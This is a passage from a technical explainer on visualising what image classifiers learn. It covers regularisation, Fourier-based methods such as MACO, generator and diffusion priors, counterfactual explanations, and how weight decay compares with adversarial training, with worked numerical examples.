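Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with values 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, while 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, so the penalty is lower for one clean edge than for repeated flicker. A gradual ramp from 0 to 1 also has a total variation of 1, so the penalty is the same for soft and sharp edges. If the differences are squared, the penalty is still 1 for the sharp edge but only a third for a ramp of three equal steps. A strong penalty of either kind discourages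 genuine edges, and the absolute version tends to leave flat patches with little texture.

The program can also randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each gradient step, so that the search raises the average activation over many versions of the image rather than the activation for one exact arrangement of pixels. Suppose a linear unit responds to stripes one pixel wide. Shifting the stripes by one pixel swaps light and dark, which changes the unit's activation from +1 to −1, so the average over the two positions is zero. The same shift hardly changes a wave 64 pixels long, which keeps almost all of its effect. The activations don't cancel so exactly in deep networks, but the example shows why random movements weaken fine patterns most.

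*Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps to make its pictures of GoogLeNet. At each step, the program padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding. The movements are small because large ones would exclude some features. If the rotations covered the full circle, for example, the image would also have to score well upside down, so the search would lose any feature that depends on which way is up.

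Researchers still use these methods. *SALVE* (2025) combines an L2 penalty, total variation and random movements to draw the features inside a network. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses random rotation, scaling and cropping to avoid high-frequency artefacts.

### Choosing the settings

Yosinski and colleagues found that each of their four operations helped somewhat on its own, but combinations worked better. To choose the settings, they tried 300 random combinations, looked at the resulting images and kept four combinations that complemented each other.

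| Decay θ | Blur width | Steps between blurs | Norm percentile clipped | Contribution percentile clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | no blur | – | 20 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 90 |

For the class "gorilla", the combination with strong decay and no blur produced mostly fine patterns. Clipping half the pixels by norm left a sparse set of important regions, and clipping 90% by contribution leaves content in at most a tenth of the pixels. Yosinski and colleagues judged the combination with the widest blur and almost no decay the best single choice, and used it for most of their published pictures. They still recommend looking at all four together, because each shows something different.

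The researchers report that one can nearly always guess the class from a set of these images. However, they chose the settings by eye to make the images recognisable, and hand-picked the images shown for each class. The pictures show that a search guided by a classifier can produce a recognisable gorilla, but they aren't a fair sample of what the method produces for a new class with fixed settings.

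### The regulariser as a prior

All these operations can be interpreted in Bayesian terms, with the regulariser acting as an image prior. When the search maximises log p(y|x) − R(x), the term −R(x) stands in for log p(x), up to a constant, so the image must be probable under the prior as well as classified as y. If y is "gorilla", a photograph of a beach fails because the classifier gives that class a low probability, even though the prior favours the image. Static can get a high gorilla probability, but it is improbable under a good prior.

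The match with Bayesian inference is exact only for some penalties. Many searches raise the logit instead of log p(y|x), and random movements change the score being raised rather than the prior. Still, the Bayesian interpretation makes it possible to ask which images are likely under a given penalty.

The L2 penalty λ‖x‖² does little to favour recognisable images over noise. It corresponds to a prior in which every pixel varies independently around the average with a variance of 1/(2λ), and a typical image drawn from that prior looks like static. If you shuffle the pixels of a photograph at random, each keeping its distance from the average, the penalty doesn't change. Total variation penalises the shuffled image much more than the original, because shuffling puts unlike pixels next to each other.

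The difference between a weak prior and a better one shows up even in a linear score. Suppose an image consists of a smooth pattern with strength s and a fine pattern with strength f, and the classifier's score is

S = s + 10f.

The classifier has a weight of 1 on the smooth pattern and 10 on the fine one. With an L2 penalty of ½(s² + f²) on the patterns' strengths, s and f, the best values are s = 1 and f = 10, so the fine detail is ten times stronger. Doubling the penalty halves both values. More L2 regularisation therefore makes the picture fainter without changing its proportion of fine detail.

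Now use a prior that expects the smooth pattern to have a variance of 100 and the fine one a variance of 1. For each pattern, with strength x_i, weight w_i and variance σ_i², the search maximises

w_i x_i − x_i² / (2σ_i²).

This stops rising when x_i = σ_i² w_i, so the best strength is the variance times the weight. That gives s = 100 and f = 10, and the smooth pattern is now ten times stronger.

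| Image | Smooth pattern | Fine pattern | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best under the L2 penalty | 1 | 10 | 101 |
| Best under the prior | 100 | 10 | 200 |
| The same, scaled down to the size of the first | 10 | 1 | 20 |

The prior changes which image the search returns but leaves the classifier unchanged. The classifier still responds ten times as strongly to the fine pattern, and the fine-grained image still scores 101, about five times as much as a smooth image of the same size.

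A variance ratio of 100 to 1 is plausible. Fort and Whitaker note that the power of a pattern in photographs falls roughly with the square of its spatial frequency. A pattern ten times finer therefore has about a hundredth of the variance.

The example also shows how regularisation can mislead. Someone who sees that the picture is mostly smooth pattern might conclude that the classifier relies mainly on that pattern, when the opposite is true. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns more generally that hand-designed constraints may introduce external biases.

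### Penalising frequencies or rescaling them

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves of different widths and directions. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). This form allows two ways of limiting fine detail that are easy to confuse.

A frequency penalty lowers an image's score more for fine waves than for broad ones. Blurring the image at each step amounts to such a penalty. The penalty changes which image scores highest, as the prior did in the example.

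The other way is to optimise the waves' strengths in rescaled units, chosen so that every frequency has equal energy in typical photographs. The score and any penalty stay the same, but a step of the same length now changes a broad wave much more than a fine one. In optimisation, this is called preconditioning. In the example, we can write s = 10u and f = v, so the score becomes

S = 10u + 10v.

Starting from zero, a step size of 0.1 gives u = 1 and v = 1, so s = 10 and f = 1. An ordinary step of the same size would give s = 0.1 and f = 1. The rescaled step therefore makes the smooth pattern ten times as strong as the other pattern, the same ratio as in the prior, without any penalty.

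However, rescaling doesn't change which image is best. With the L2 penalty on s and f, both searches eventually reach s = 1 and f = 10. The rescaled search builds up the smooth pattern first, so it passes through much smoother images on the way, but with enough small steps it ends at the same fine-grained image. Changing the final image would require penalising u² + v² instead, which is the same as using the prior.

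In a deep network, the score has many local maxima, and rescaling can also affect which of them the search reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether rescaling only speeds up the search or also regularises it. The images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so the search hadn't finished, but rescaling also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other regulariser turned off. The pictures looked much better with rescaling, and better still with random movements added, though according to the article a fair comparison is difficult because each method needs its own settings.

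The sign step used to attack photographs has the opposite effect and increases high frequencies, as *Feature Visualization* shows.

### Fixing the magnitudes

Rescaling slows down fine detail but doesn't prevent it, and on newer networks that wasn't enough. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the rescaled Fourier method to draw all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a vision transformer. The images had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do. They didn't see this in older networks such as VGG, a convolutional design from 2014. The usual remedy for deeper networks is to add more and larger random movements, but they report that no number of them worked on modern designs.

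Their own method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over a set of photographs and optimises only the phases:

x = F⁻¹( r e^{iφ} ).

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, r holds the fixed magnitudes and φ holds the phases. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values to optimise and removes the need to choose a penalty strength. The phases stay free because people recognise objects mainly by phase, which sets the positions of the waves and so determines where edges and shapes appear.

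In the two-pattern example, MACO would fix the strengths at their typical values of 10 and 1, the square roots of the variances. The search could still move each pattern to where the classifier responds most, which would give a score of 20, but it could not strengthen the fine pattern.

An image with natural magnitudes but random phases looks something like clouds, so the objects still have to come from the classifier's gradient. MACO also adds random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel value and takes random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

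Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the rescaled Fourier method on 500 classes and three networks. They measured how often six other classifiers, which weren't used to optimise the images, assigned them to the intended class. MACO did better in all 18 combinations of network and classifier, with rates from 48% to 97%, compared with 20% to 64% for the Fourier method. They also measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features of the synthesised images with features of photographs; lower is better. MACO improved FID modestly, from 250.25 to 230.68 on one transformer and from 318.15 to 312.66 on a convolutional network.

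Images that look like photographs score better on these tests, but Fel and colleagues accept that realism isn't the same as a good explanation. MACO doesn't let an image depart from the natural spectrum, which may be necessary to reveal a misleading feature that a network has picked up, such as a dependence on unusually strong grain. Researchers have still adopted the method. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), for example, uses it to draw what the neurons behind a prediction respond to.

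### Building an image from many resolutions

Fort and Whitaker hold back fine detail without using Fourier transforms. In their method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, the image is a sum of components at resolutions from 1 by 1 up to 224 by 224 pixels. Each is enlarged to full size before the addition, and a smooth function then squeezes the total into the valid range:

x = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) ).

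The search adjusts all the components P_r at once to increase the cosine similarity between the image's CLIP embedding and a caption's. It therefore optimises for a match to a description rather than for a class logit.

A two-pixel image shows how the sum favours broad patterns. Each pixel is its own value plus a shared value c, so x₁ = c + p₁ and x₂ = c + p₂. With a step size of 1, a gradient of 1 at both pixels raises c by 2 and each p by 1, so both pixels rise by 3. A gradient of 1 at one pixel and −1 at the other leaves c unchanged, so the pixels move by only 1 and −1. Overall brightness therefore changes three times as fast as the contrast between the pixels. Larger images have many more shared components, and each favours patterns at least as broad as its own pixels.

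This makes the method a kind of preconditioning. The 224 by 224 component alone could still produce practically any image, including noise, so summing the components slows the formation of noise but doesn't rule it out. The searches also run for only 100 steps. Each step averages over 32 versions of the image, each randomly shifted by up to 56 pixels and with added noise of standard deviation 0.2. Fort and Whitaker found that neither the shifts nor the noise was enough alone.

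The main evidence is visual. Optimising pixels directly produces noise. Random changes and an ensemble of three CLIP models gave the noise some structure, and summing over resolutions then produced a coherent picture. The resulting images include volcanoes, a winter scene in Cambridge and clearly recognisable national flags. The only numerical check is that the power spectrum of a generated image has a slope of about −2, as in photographs. This is a weak test of recognisability, because cloud-like images with random phases can also pass it.

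Fort and Whitaker don't give success rates, but report that image quality varies between runs and captions. Some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing images, for no obvious reason. They also had to steer the search away from writing the caption in the picture, by lowering the image's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". Written words look natural enough to satisfy any smoothness prior, so the regulariser alone couldn't have prevented this shortcut.

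### Matching the features of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) moves further from hand-made rules. To draw a class, the method records how strongly each channel in several layers of the network responds to photographs of that class. It then optimises an image until the channels' responses to it have a similar distribution, instead of optimising it to raise the class logit.

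The method compares two distributions by sorting both lists of activations and adding up the squared differences. For example, activations of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4 match 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3 fairly closely, because the sorted lists differ by only 0.1 at each place. Sorting ignores where in the image each activation occurs, so the result needn't copy the layout of any photograph. An image with the same dog's ear repeated twenty times matches poorly, because it has far more high activations than the photographs do. The method keeps L2 and total variation penalties as minor additions to clean up noise.

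Görgün and colleagues tested whether the network used in the search classified the images as the intended class, and whether a CLIP model not used in the search did the same.

| Network | MACO, same network | VITAL, same network | MACO, CLIP | VITAL, CLIP | Photographs, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.43% | 99.90% | 12.87% | 66.62% | 69.11% |
| ConvNeXt | 66.07% | 99.97% | 7.20% | 63.53% | 65.66% |
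| DenseNet-121 | 9.20% | 99.93% | 9.33% | 58.70% | 70.64% |
| ViT-L/16 | 44.33% | 99.80% | 3.93% | 68.17% | 64.78% |
| ViT-L/32 | 24.87% | 89.60% | 17.53% | 55.97% | 65.83% |

CLIP classifies the VITAL images for most of the networks nearly as well as it classifies photographs. The low MACO figures are harder to interpret. Some misses are normal when a search raises only the logit, but ResNet-50 rejected 70% of the MACO images made for it. That is odd, because six other classifiers accepted 82% to 97% of the MACO images made for a similar network in Fel and colleagues' tests. Görgün and colleagues ran MACO at 224 by 224 pixels, whereas Fel and colleagues used 512 by 512. The smaller size may have put MACO at a disadvantage, so the table probably overstates the difference between the methods.

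The comparison also included DeepInversion, an earlier method that raises the logit and matches simpler statistics of the network's features. ResNet-50 classified 100% of DeepInversion's images correctly, but CLIP classified only 29.90% correctly. ResNet-50's classifications alone would not have distinguished these images from the VITAL ones.

VITAL also had much better FID scores than MACO, but this is weaker evidence because FID here measures how closely features match those of photographs, which is what VITAL optimises. VITAL's use of photographs also matters for the Bayesian reading. MACO takes only an average spectrum from its photographs, so the gorilla in its image comes from the classifier. VITAL takes features from photographs of gorillas, so part of what makes the picture recognisable may come from those photographs rather than from anything the network uses to decide on the class.

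### The cost in confidence

Optimising an image for a regulariser as well as the class score usually lowers the classifier's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues measured this on AlexNet, where gradient ascent without regularisation had reached 99.99% confidence. With L2 decay of 1% per step, the average confidence was 98.591%. They then reduced the decay to 0.1%, blurred the image slightly after every step, and set the faintest 20% of pixels to zero. Finally, they lowered the step size and blurred slightly more. Many classes then never reached 99%, though some of the pictures were clearer.

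The smaller step size matters because decay and blur remove the same share of the image however short the gradient step is. In the formula for decay, the largest value a pixel can reach is proportional to the step size η, so lowering η without also lowering the decay makes the regularisation stronger.

The loss in confidence is small because the last few percentage points add little to the search objective. Going from 98.591% to 99.99% raises log p(y|x) by only 0.014, so even a slight improvement in log p(x) outweighs it. A drop from 99.99% to 50% would lower log p(y|x) by 0.69, which is still small compared with the difference in log p(x) between static and a photograph under any reasonable prior.

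Regularisation can lower an image's logit substantially. Fel and colleagues tested MACO on one transformer with and without some of its parts. The full method gave an average logit of 5.12. Without the random crops, the noise and the mask that hides unimportant areas of the finished picture, the average was 11.7. Removing the random movements from the rescaled Fourier method raised the logit from 3.22 to 12.4. The images with higher logits were less like photographs, with the FID rising from 211.0 to 324.5 for MACO and from 259.0 to 312.5 for the Fourier method. Fixing the magnitudes, as MACO does, seems to lower the logit little by itself, since 11.7 is close to 12.4. Most of the drop comes from requiring the image to score well under random changes.

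Regularising the image does not eliminate fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues used the same AlexNet weights in all their runs, so the network would still classify the unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence.

The hand-made penalties also do not reliably distinguish fooling images from natural ones. Blur and total variation suppress grain, but many of the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved with pattern-producing networks consist of smooth shapes and regular stripes, and a slight blur would hardly alter broad stripes.

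## Using a trained image generator as the regulariser

Blur and total variation contain no information about how a whole bird or piano fits together. Some of that information can come from a generator, a second neural network that is trained on photographs and turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. A search can adjust those numbers instead of the pixels, or it can combine the classifier's gradient with that of a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator. The pictures look far more natural, but it is harder to tell which network a detail came from.

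### Searching over the generator's input

The list of numbers that a generator takes as input is its code, z, and G(z) is the image it draws. The task becomes

z* = arg max over z of ( a_i(G(z)) − R(z) ),

where the penalty R now applies to the code. Both networks keep their weights. Backpropagation runs from the activation through the classifier to the image, as before, and then on through the generator to the code. The gradient for one code value adds up the effects of every pixel which that value changes, so each step changes many pixels together.

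The four-pixel classifier with weights (1, −2, 3, −1) can be paired with a generator that turns two code values, z₁ and z₂, into the image (z₁, z₁, z₂, z₂). The gradients of the logit are 1 − 2 = −1 for z₁ and 3 − 1 = 2 for z₂. With pixel values limited to between 0 and 1, the search ends at (0, 0, 1, 1), which has a logit of 2 and a confidence of 88.1%. The highest-scoring image, (1, 0, 1, 0), still has a logit of 4, but this generator can't draw it.

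In 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied the idea to ImageNet classifiers in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. They used a generator that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained to rebuild photographs from the 4,096 numbers CaffeNet computes in its first fully connected layer. The generator was trained to make each rebuilt image resemble the original pixel by pixel, produce similar features in an earlier layer of CaffeNet, and fool a discriminator, a second network trained at the same time to tell rebuilt images from real ones.

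The generator learned only from the codes of real photographs, so a search that strays far from such codes may produce poor pictures. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added a small L2 penalty on the code, with a weight of 0.005. They also kept each code value between zero and an upper limit of three standard deviations, calculated from the codes of validation photographs. Restricting the values to this range improved the pictures substantially.

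The choice of layer mattered too, because codes from earlier, convolutional layers tended to produce repeated fragments. The researchers suggest this happens because each value in such a code describes only a small area, so the search adjusts each area without using information about how many robins, for example, are in the whole picture. Values in a fully connected layer depend on the whole image. As with the hand-made regularisers, the researchers chose the settings that gave the best-looking pictures.

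### Whether one generator works for other classifiers

Training a new generator for every classifier would take a lot of computation, so Nguyen and colleagues reused one generator on networks with different training data. It worked well for an AlexNet trained on MIT Places, a set of 2.5 million photographs of 205 types of scene. The pictures were less sharp for a network trained to recognise 101 human activities in video frames. That network's design was heavily modified from CaffeNet's, and its training images mostly showed people rather than objects.

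To test the effect of architecture separately, they used GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet, both trained on ImageNet like CaffeNet. The images got worse as the architecture differed more from CaffeNet's. The generator may suit CaffeNet's features best, or the gradient may weaken as it passes back through a deeper network. Either way, a poor image from ResNet isn't good evidence that ResNet has learned less about the object. All these comparisons also rely on people's judgement of the images.

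### Plug and Play Generative Networks

Different starting codes often led to nearly the same picture. For the cardoon, a thistle-like plant, the search kept drawing a close-up of a single plant against a green background. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, wanted a range of images instead of one high-scoring composition. They used the update

z ← z + ε₁( D(z) − z ) + ε₂ ∂log P_c(G(z))/∂z + noise.

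The middle term raises the probability of class c, and the noise helps the search move from one picture to another. D is a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to restore codes altered by random noise. The difference D(z) − z points towards a more ordinary code.

Suppose a code value follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, and training adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.01. If the noisy value is 0.9, the best estimate of the original is 0.82, because four fifths of the total variance comes from the code. The denoiser therefore moves the value by −0.08. Dividing by the noise variance gives −8, which is the slope of the log-probability of noisy values at 0.9. A denoiser can thus supply the gradient of log p(z) without anyone calculating p(z).

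The first version applied denoising to pixels, but it modelled photographs poorly and moved slowly from one image to another. A version with a separate denoiser for codes moved faster but didn't improve the pictures much. The best version used the generator itself for denoising. It generated an image from the code, then passed that image through CaffeNet to get a new code. Giving the denoising term too much weight made the pictures generic rather than typical of the class.

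"Plug and play" means one can replace the classifier and keep the generator. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a captioning network, then searched for images to match captions such as one about a red car parked beside a road. Many results were reasonable. The method often failed on people and giraffes, which weren't among the generator's training classes. It also produced unrecognisable images with high-scoring captions, so a generator trained on photographs doesn't rule out fooling images.

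### Classifier guidance in diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to photographs, across a range of noise levels. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. Its noise prediction also gives ∇log p(x), the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable, for the same reason as in the denoising example.

To draw a chosen class y, we need the gradient of log p(x|y) instead. By Bayes' rule, log p(x|y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x) − log p(y). The last term doesn't depend on the image, so

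∇log p(x|y) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(y|x).

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right. The second is the classifier's input gradient for the log-probability of y. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, added it at every step. A diffusion model draws its next, less noisy image from a Gaussian distribution with a mean μ and a variance Σ, and guidance moves the mean to

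μ + sΣ ∇log p(y|x).

This treats log p(y|x) as linear over the short distance covered by one step. The number s is the guidance scale.

Multiplying the gradient by s amounts to replacing p(y|x) with p(y|x)^s. Suppose two images are equally likely under the diffusion model, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 90% and 50% for the target class. A scale of 1 favours the first by a factor of 1.8, and a scale of 10 by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. A high scale therefore concentrates the results on images that the classifier is most confident about, and gives the prior less influence. (The interpretation isn't exact for the whole process. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, cite a proof that scales other than 1 don't generally correspond to a valid probability distribution.)

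The table shows Dhariwal and Nichol's results on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real photographs, and recall is the share of real photographs that fall within the range of generated ones. In half of the rows, the diffusion model also receives the class label directly.

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
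|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With labels | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

In early tests without labels, the classifier gave the target class a probability of around 50% for images generated at a scale of 1, but people looking at the images didn't see that class. Larger scales raised the probability to nearly 100% and made the images show the class. In the published example, a scale of 10 produced convincing corgis. Perhaps the larger scales didn't produce more static because the later denoising steps remove most of the fine patterns, so that mainly broad changes survive.

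Dhariwal and Nichol trained the classifiers in these experiments on images with the same range of noise levels as the diffusion model, because nearly every intermediate image contains noise. A classifier trained only on clean photographs may have a useless gradient on such images.

Retraining is no help to someone who wants to explain an existing classifier, because it produces a different one. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, instead give the classifier an estimate of the finished picture. A noisy image is x_t = √ᾱ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) ε, where x₀ is the clean image, ε is the noise and ᾱ sets the proportions. Putting in the diffusion model's noise prediction ε̂ and solving for x₀ gives

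x̂₀ = ( x_t − √(1 − ᾱ) ε̂ ) / √ᾱ.

The classifier then receives an image closer to a photograph. The gradient has to pass back through the diffusion model as well, which takes a lot of memory.

### Whether an ordinary classifier still adds meaningless detail

Ordinary training teaches a classifier to give correct outputs but does little to control its gradients. To test whether this matters under a strong prior, Kawar and colleagues trained a robust version of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier on adversarially altered noisy images. They generated 50,000 images at 128 by 128 pixels with each classifier as the guide. The ordinary classifier lowered the FID from 5.91 without guidance to 2.97, and the robust one lowered it to 2.85. Switching from the ordinary classifier to the robust one raised precision from 0.78 to 0.82 but reduced recall from 0.59 to 0.56.

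The difference in FID is small, and FID may not be a reliable measure here. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that guided sampling resembles a gradient-based attack on a classifier. FID also uses a classifier's features, so guidance could improve the score without improving the images. The paper avoids this problem by combining two diffusion predictions, one with the class label and one without. This method uses no separate classifier, so it can't be used to inspect one.

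Kawar and colleagues also asked people to compare 200 pairs of images, each pair made with the same label and random seed. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier's image, 32.4% favoured the ordinary classifier's, and the rest reported no difference. This preference is real but modest, though the test setup helped the ordinary classifier. That classifier had been trained on noisy images, which tends to make gradients more meaningful, and the diffusion model was given the class label, so it could generate the class without a classifier's guidance.

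Augustin and colleagues' experiments were harder, because they used standard classifiers and a diffusion model without labels. They were making counterfactual explanations, which are small, realistic changes to a photograph that lead the classifier to name a different class. They started from a photograph with noise added up to the halfway point of the diffusion process, and penalised distance from the original. With a standard Swin transformer as the guide, a picture of a ladybird was classified as a "weevil" with 99% confidence although it had hardly changed, so the result was much like an adversarial example.

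The prior probably fails on adversarial examples because they still look natural, so log p(x) barely falls. A search that starts from pure noise has no photograph to stay close to, so it must produce an image of some object.

To get visible changes, Augustin and colleagues added a robust classifier. Its gradient replaces the ordinary classifier's gradient if the two are within a chosen angle, 30° in later tests. Otherwise, the method uses the direction closest to the robust gradient that is still within 30° of the ordinary one. That direction combines 0.87 of the ordinary gradient's direction with 0.5 of a perpendicular direction supplied by the robust classifier. A small enough step this way still raises the ordinary classifier's confidence. With this method, the Swin transformer produced a recognisable weevil.

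It is unclear which classifier the weevil comes from. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle between the ordinary and robust classifiers' gradients for 100 images over 100 steps, and found that it exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases. The method therefore almost always mixes in the robust classifier's direction. Although the ordinary gradient has the larger share of each step, the visible change may come mostly from the robust one. The paper concludes that the changes can't be attributed to the ordinary classifier alone.

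An experiment on photographs of the retina suggests that the diffusion model can cause changes of its own. When an ordinary classifier guided the diffusion model in *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), the lesions added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable, but the lesions in diseased eyes disappeared. If the classifier's gradient is too poor to draw a lesion, it probably wasn't responsible for erasing one so cleanly. The diffusion model may tend to redraw damaged areas as healthy tissue.

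### Recent uses for explaining classifiers

Researchers now often start from large text-to-image models. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt instead of a code. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, Stable Diffusion draws an image from it, and the classifier processes the image. The search lowers −log P_c to target a class, or −a_i to target a unit inside the classifier, while the diffusion model stays fixed.

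A prompt specifies little of the image and Stable Diffusion fills in the rest, so this search is unlikely to produce static. But if the best prompt for a class mentions a wolf and the picture shows snow, the classifier may be responding to the snow, or Stable Diffusion may just tend to draw wolves in snow.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) edits photographs with adversarial steps and uses a diffusion model to filter out meaningless high-frequency noise. It also penalises changes to spurious factors, which are features that often appear with a class without being part of it. This gives cleaner explanations, but it could hide a fault such as a classifier recognising boats by the water around them, because the penalty discourages changes to the water.

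*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) asks for several different counterfactuals per photograph, each ideally changing a single concept. If an edited face gains both a smile and lighter hair, one can't tell which change affected the classifier. The study acknowledges that the desired qualities of counterfactuals sometimes conflict.

### Telling the generator's contribution from the classifier's

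Fel and colleagues rejected learned generators for their own method because, they argue, no one can separate the generator's contribution to an image from the classifier's. An example that Nguyen and colleagues use to argue for synthesis shows the difficulty. When a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates a unit, we can't tell whether the grass matters. They say we can be more confident that it does if an image synthesised from scratch also contains grass. That would be a good argument if the search controlled each pixel separately. But lawn mowers are mostly on grass in the photographs used to train a generator, so a code that produces the mower may produce the grass as well.

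One experiment tested whether the generator would make pictures look natural regardless of what the classifier had learned. It used three networks of CaffeNet's design, each trained on the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies. The copies had their quarters shuffled for one network, their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. The generator stayed the same. For ordinary classes, the pictures often had coherent shapes, natural colours and sharp detail. For the altered classes, they showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or blur.

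The generator had no training on such altered images, so those properties must have come from the classifiers. This is strong evidence that the search can reveal large, consistent features of what a classifier has learned. It doesn't establish where a particular detail, such as the grass under a mower, comes from. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues accept that a powerful prior may increase the risk of misleading pictures, even though this generator proved surprisingly flexible.

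Augustin and colleagues chose a diffusion model that isn't given class labels, so that the information about the target class would come from the classifier. This is sensible and removes one obvious source of confusion, but the model's training images still included many dogs, so a classifier might supply only an ear and the diffusion model could complete the dog.

Another approach is to keep the generator fixed and change the guide. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) compared seven guides in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, including an AlexNet with random weights. If images guided by this untrained network also moved towards the target class, the cause would have to be something else, such as the diffusion model or the robust helper. They also ran the experiments with and without the robust helper, so its influence can be measured.

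Väth and colleagues judged the images using both the guide and other classifiers trained on the same data. With the robust helper, AlexNet, the guide, assigned 99% of the images to the target class, compared with 84% for a robust ResNet-50 and 45% for SimCLR, a network that first learns without labels. These figures don't show whether the images depict the class. If the other classifiers disagree with the guide, the image is probably closer to an adversarial example than to a true counterfactual. Agreement is weaker evidence that the image is a true counterfactual, since classifiers can share mistakes, and it doesn't show which network produced the object.

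The clearest check is to test the suspected feature on real photographs. The 2019 survey describes a search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The pictures showed branches but no birds. The researchers then used a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network captioned correctly. After they removed the bird with image-editing software, the caption still mentioned a bird.

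## Training the classifier so that its gradients draw recognisable objects

A regularised search does not correct the classifier's mistakes, however good the generator is. Correcting them requires changing the weights, either with a general penalty such as weight decay or by training on the mistakes.

### What weight decay does

Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear MNIST classifiers that differed only in λ, the strength of the penalty λ Σ w_i² / k, where k is the number of units in the layer.

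| Weight decay λ | Average distortion needed | Error on ordinary test digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.062 | 7.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.4% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 20% |

Multiplying λ by 10,000 slightly more than doubled the necessary change and nearly tripled the error rate.

Smaller weights alone don't make a linear classifier more robust. If we halve all the weights of the four-pixel classifier, the image with a logit of −0.5 gets −0.25 instead, and the sign step adds 0.35 instead of 0.7, so the step still changes the answer. Weight decay helps because it changes the weights relative to one another.

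Suppose two classes differ in two independent patterns. A broad pattern has an average strength of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint pattern averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Training a linear classifier on squared error gives each pattern a weight proportional to its average strength divided by the sum of its variance and λ, the strength of weight decay. Without weight decay, the broad and faint patterns have weights in the ratio 1 to 40, and the classifier gets 1.3% of images wrong if the strengths are normally distributed. But a change of 0.125 can flip its answer on a typical image. With λ = 1, the ratio becomes 5 to 1 and the necessary change rises to 1, but the error rate rises to 15% because the classifier relies less on the faint pattern, which was the more reliable of the two. Making a classifier more robust can therefore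 make it less accurate.

### How adversarial training differs from weight decay

Goodfellow and colleagues compared training on sign steps with L1 decay, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. Take a logistic classifier with labels y of 1 or −1. Its loss on an image is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = y(w·x + b) is the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. The worst change within a max-norm budget of ε lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so training on the worst case minimises

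log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m)).

(The formula in the paper also multiplies the first term by y, which is correct only when y is 1.) L1 decay minimises

log(1 + exp(−m)) + λ‖w‖₁.

The same sum of weights appears inside the exponential in the first formula and outside it in the second. This matters for images that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin. In the four-pixel classifier, ‖w‖₁ is 7, so a budget of 0.1 lowers every margin by 0.7. For an image with a margin of 0.5, this raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.80. For one with a margin of 4, it raises the loss only from 0.018 to 0.036. L1 decay with λ = 0.1 adds 0.7 in both cases, so it keeps shrinking the weights even when no attack within the budget could succeed. (A classifier that fits its training data badly has few wide margins, and adversarial training then makes the fit worse.)

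With several classes, L1 decay overestimates the danger even more, because it penalises each class's weights as if one change to the image could push every logit in its worst direction at once, which is usually impossible. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25. When they instead applied L1 decay to the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and the network's error on the training set stayed above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit.

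### One step of adversarial training

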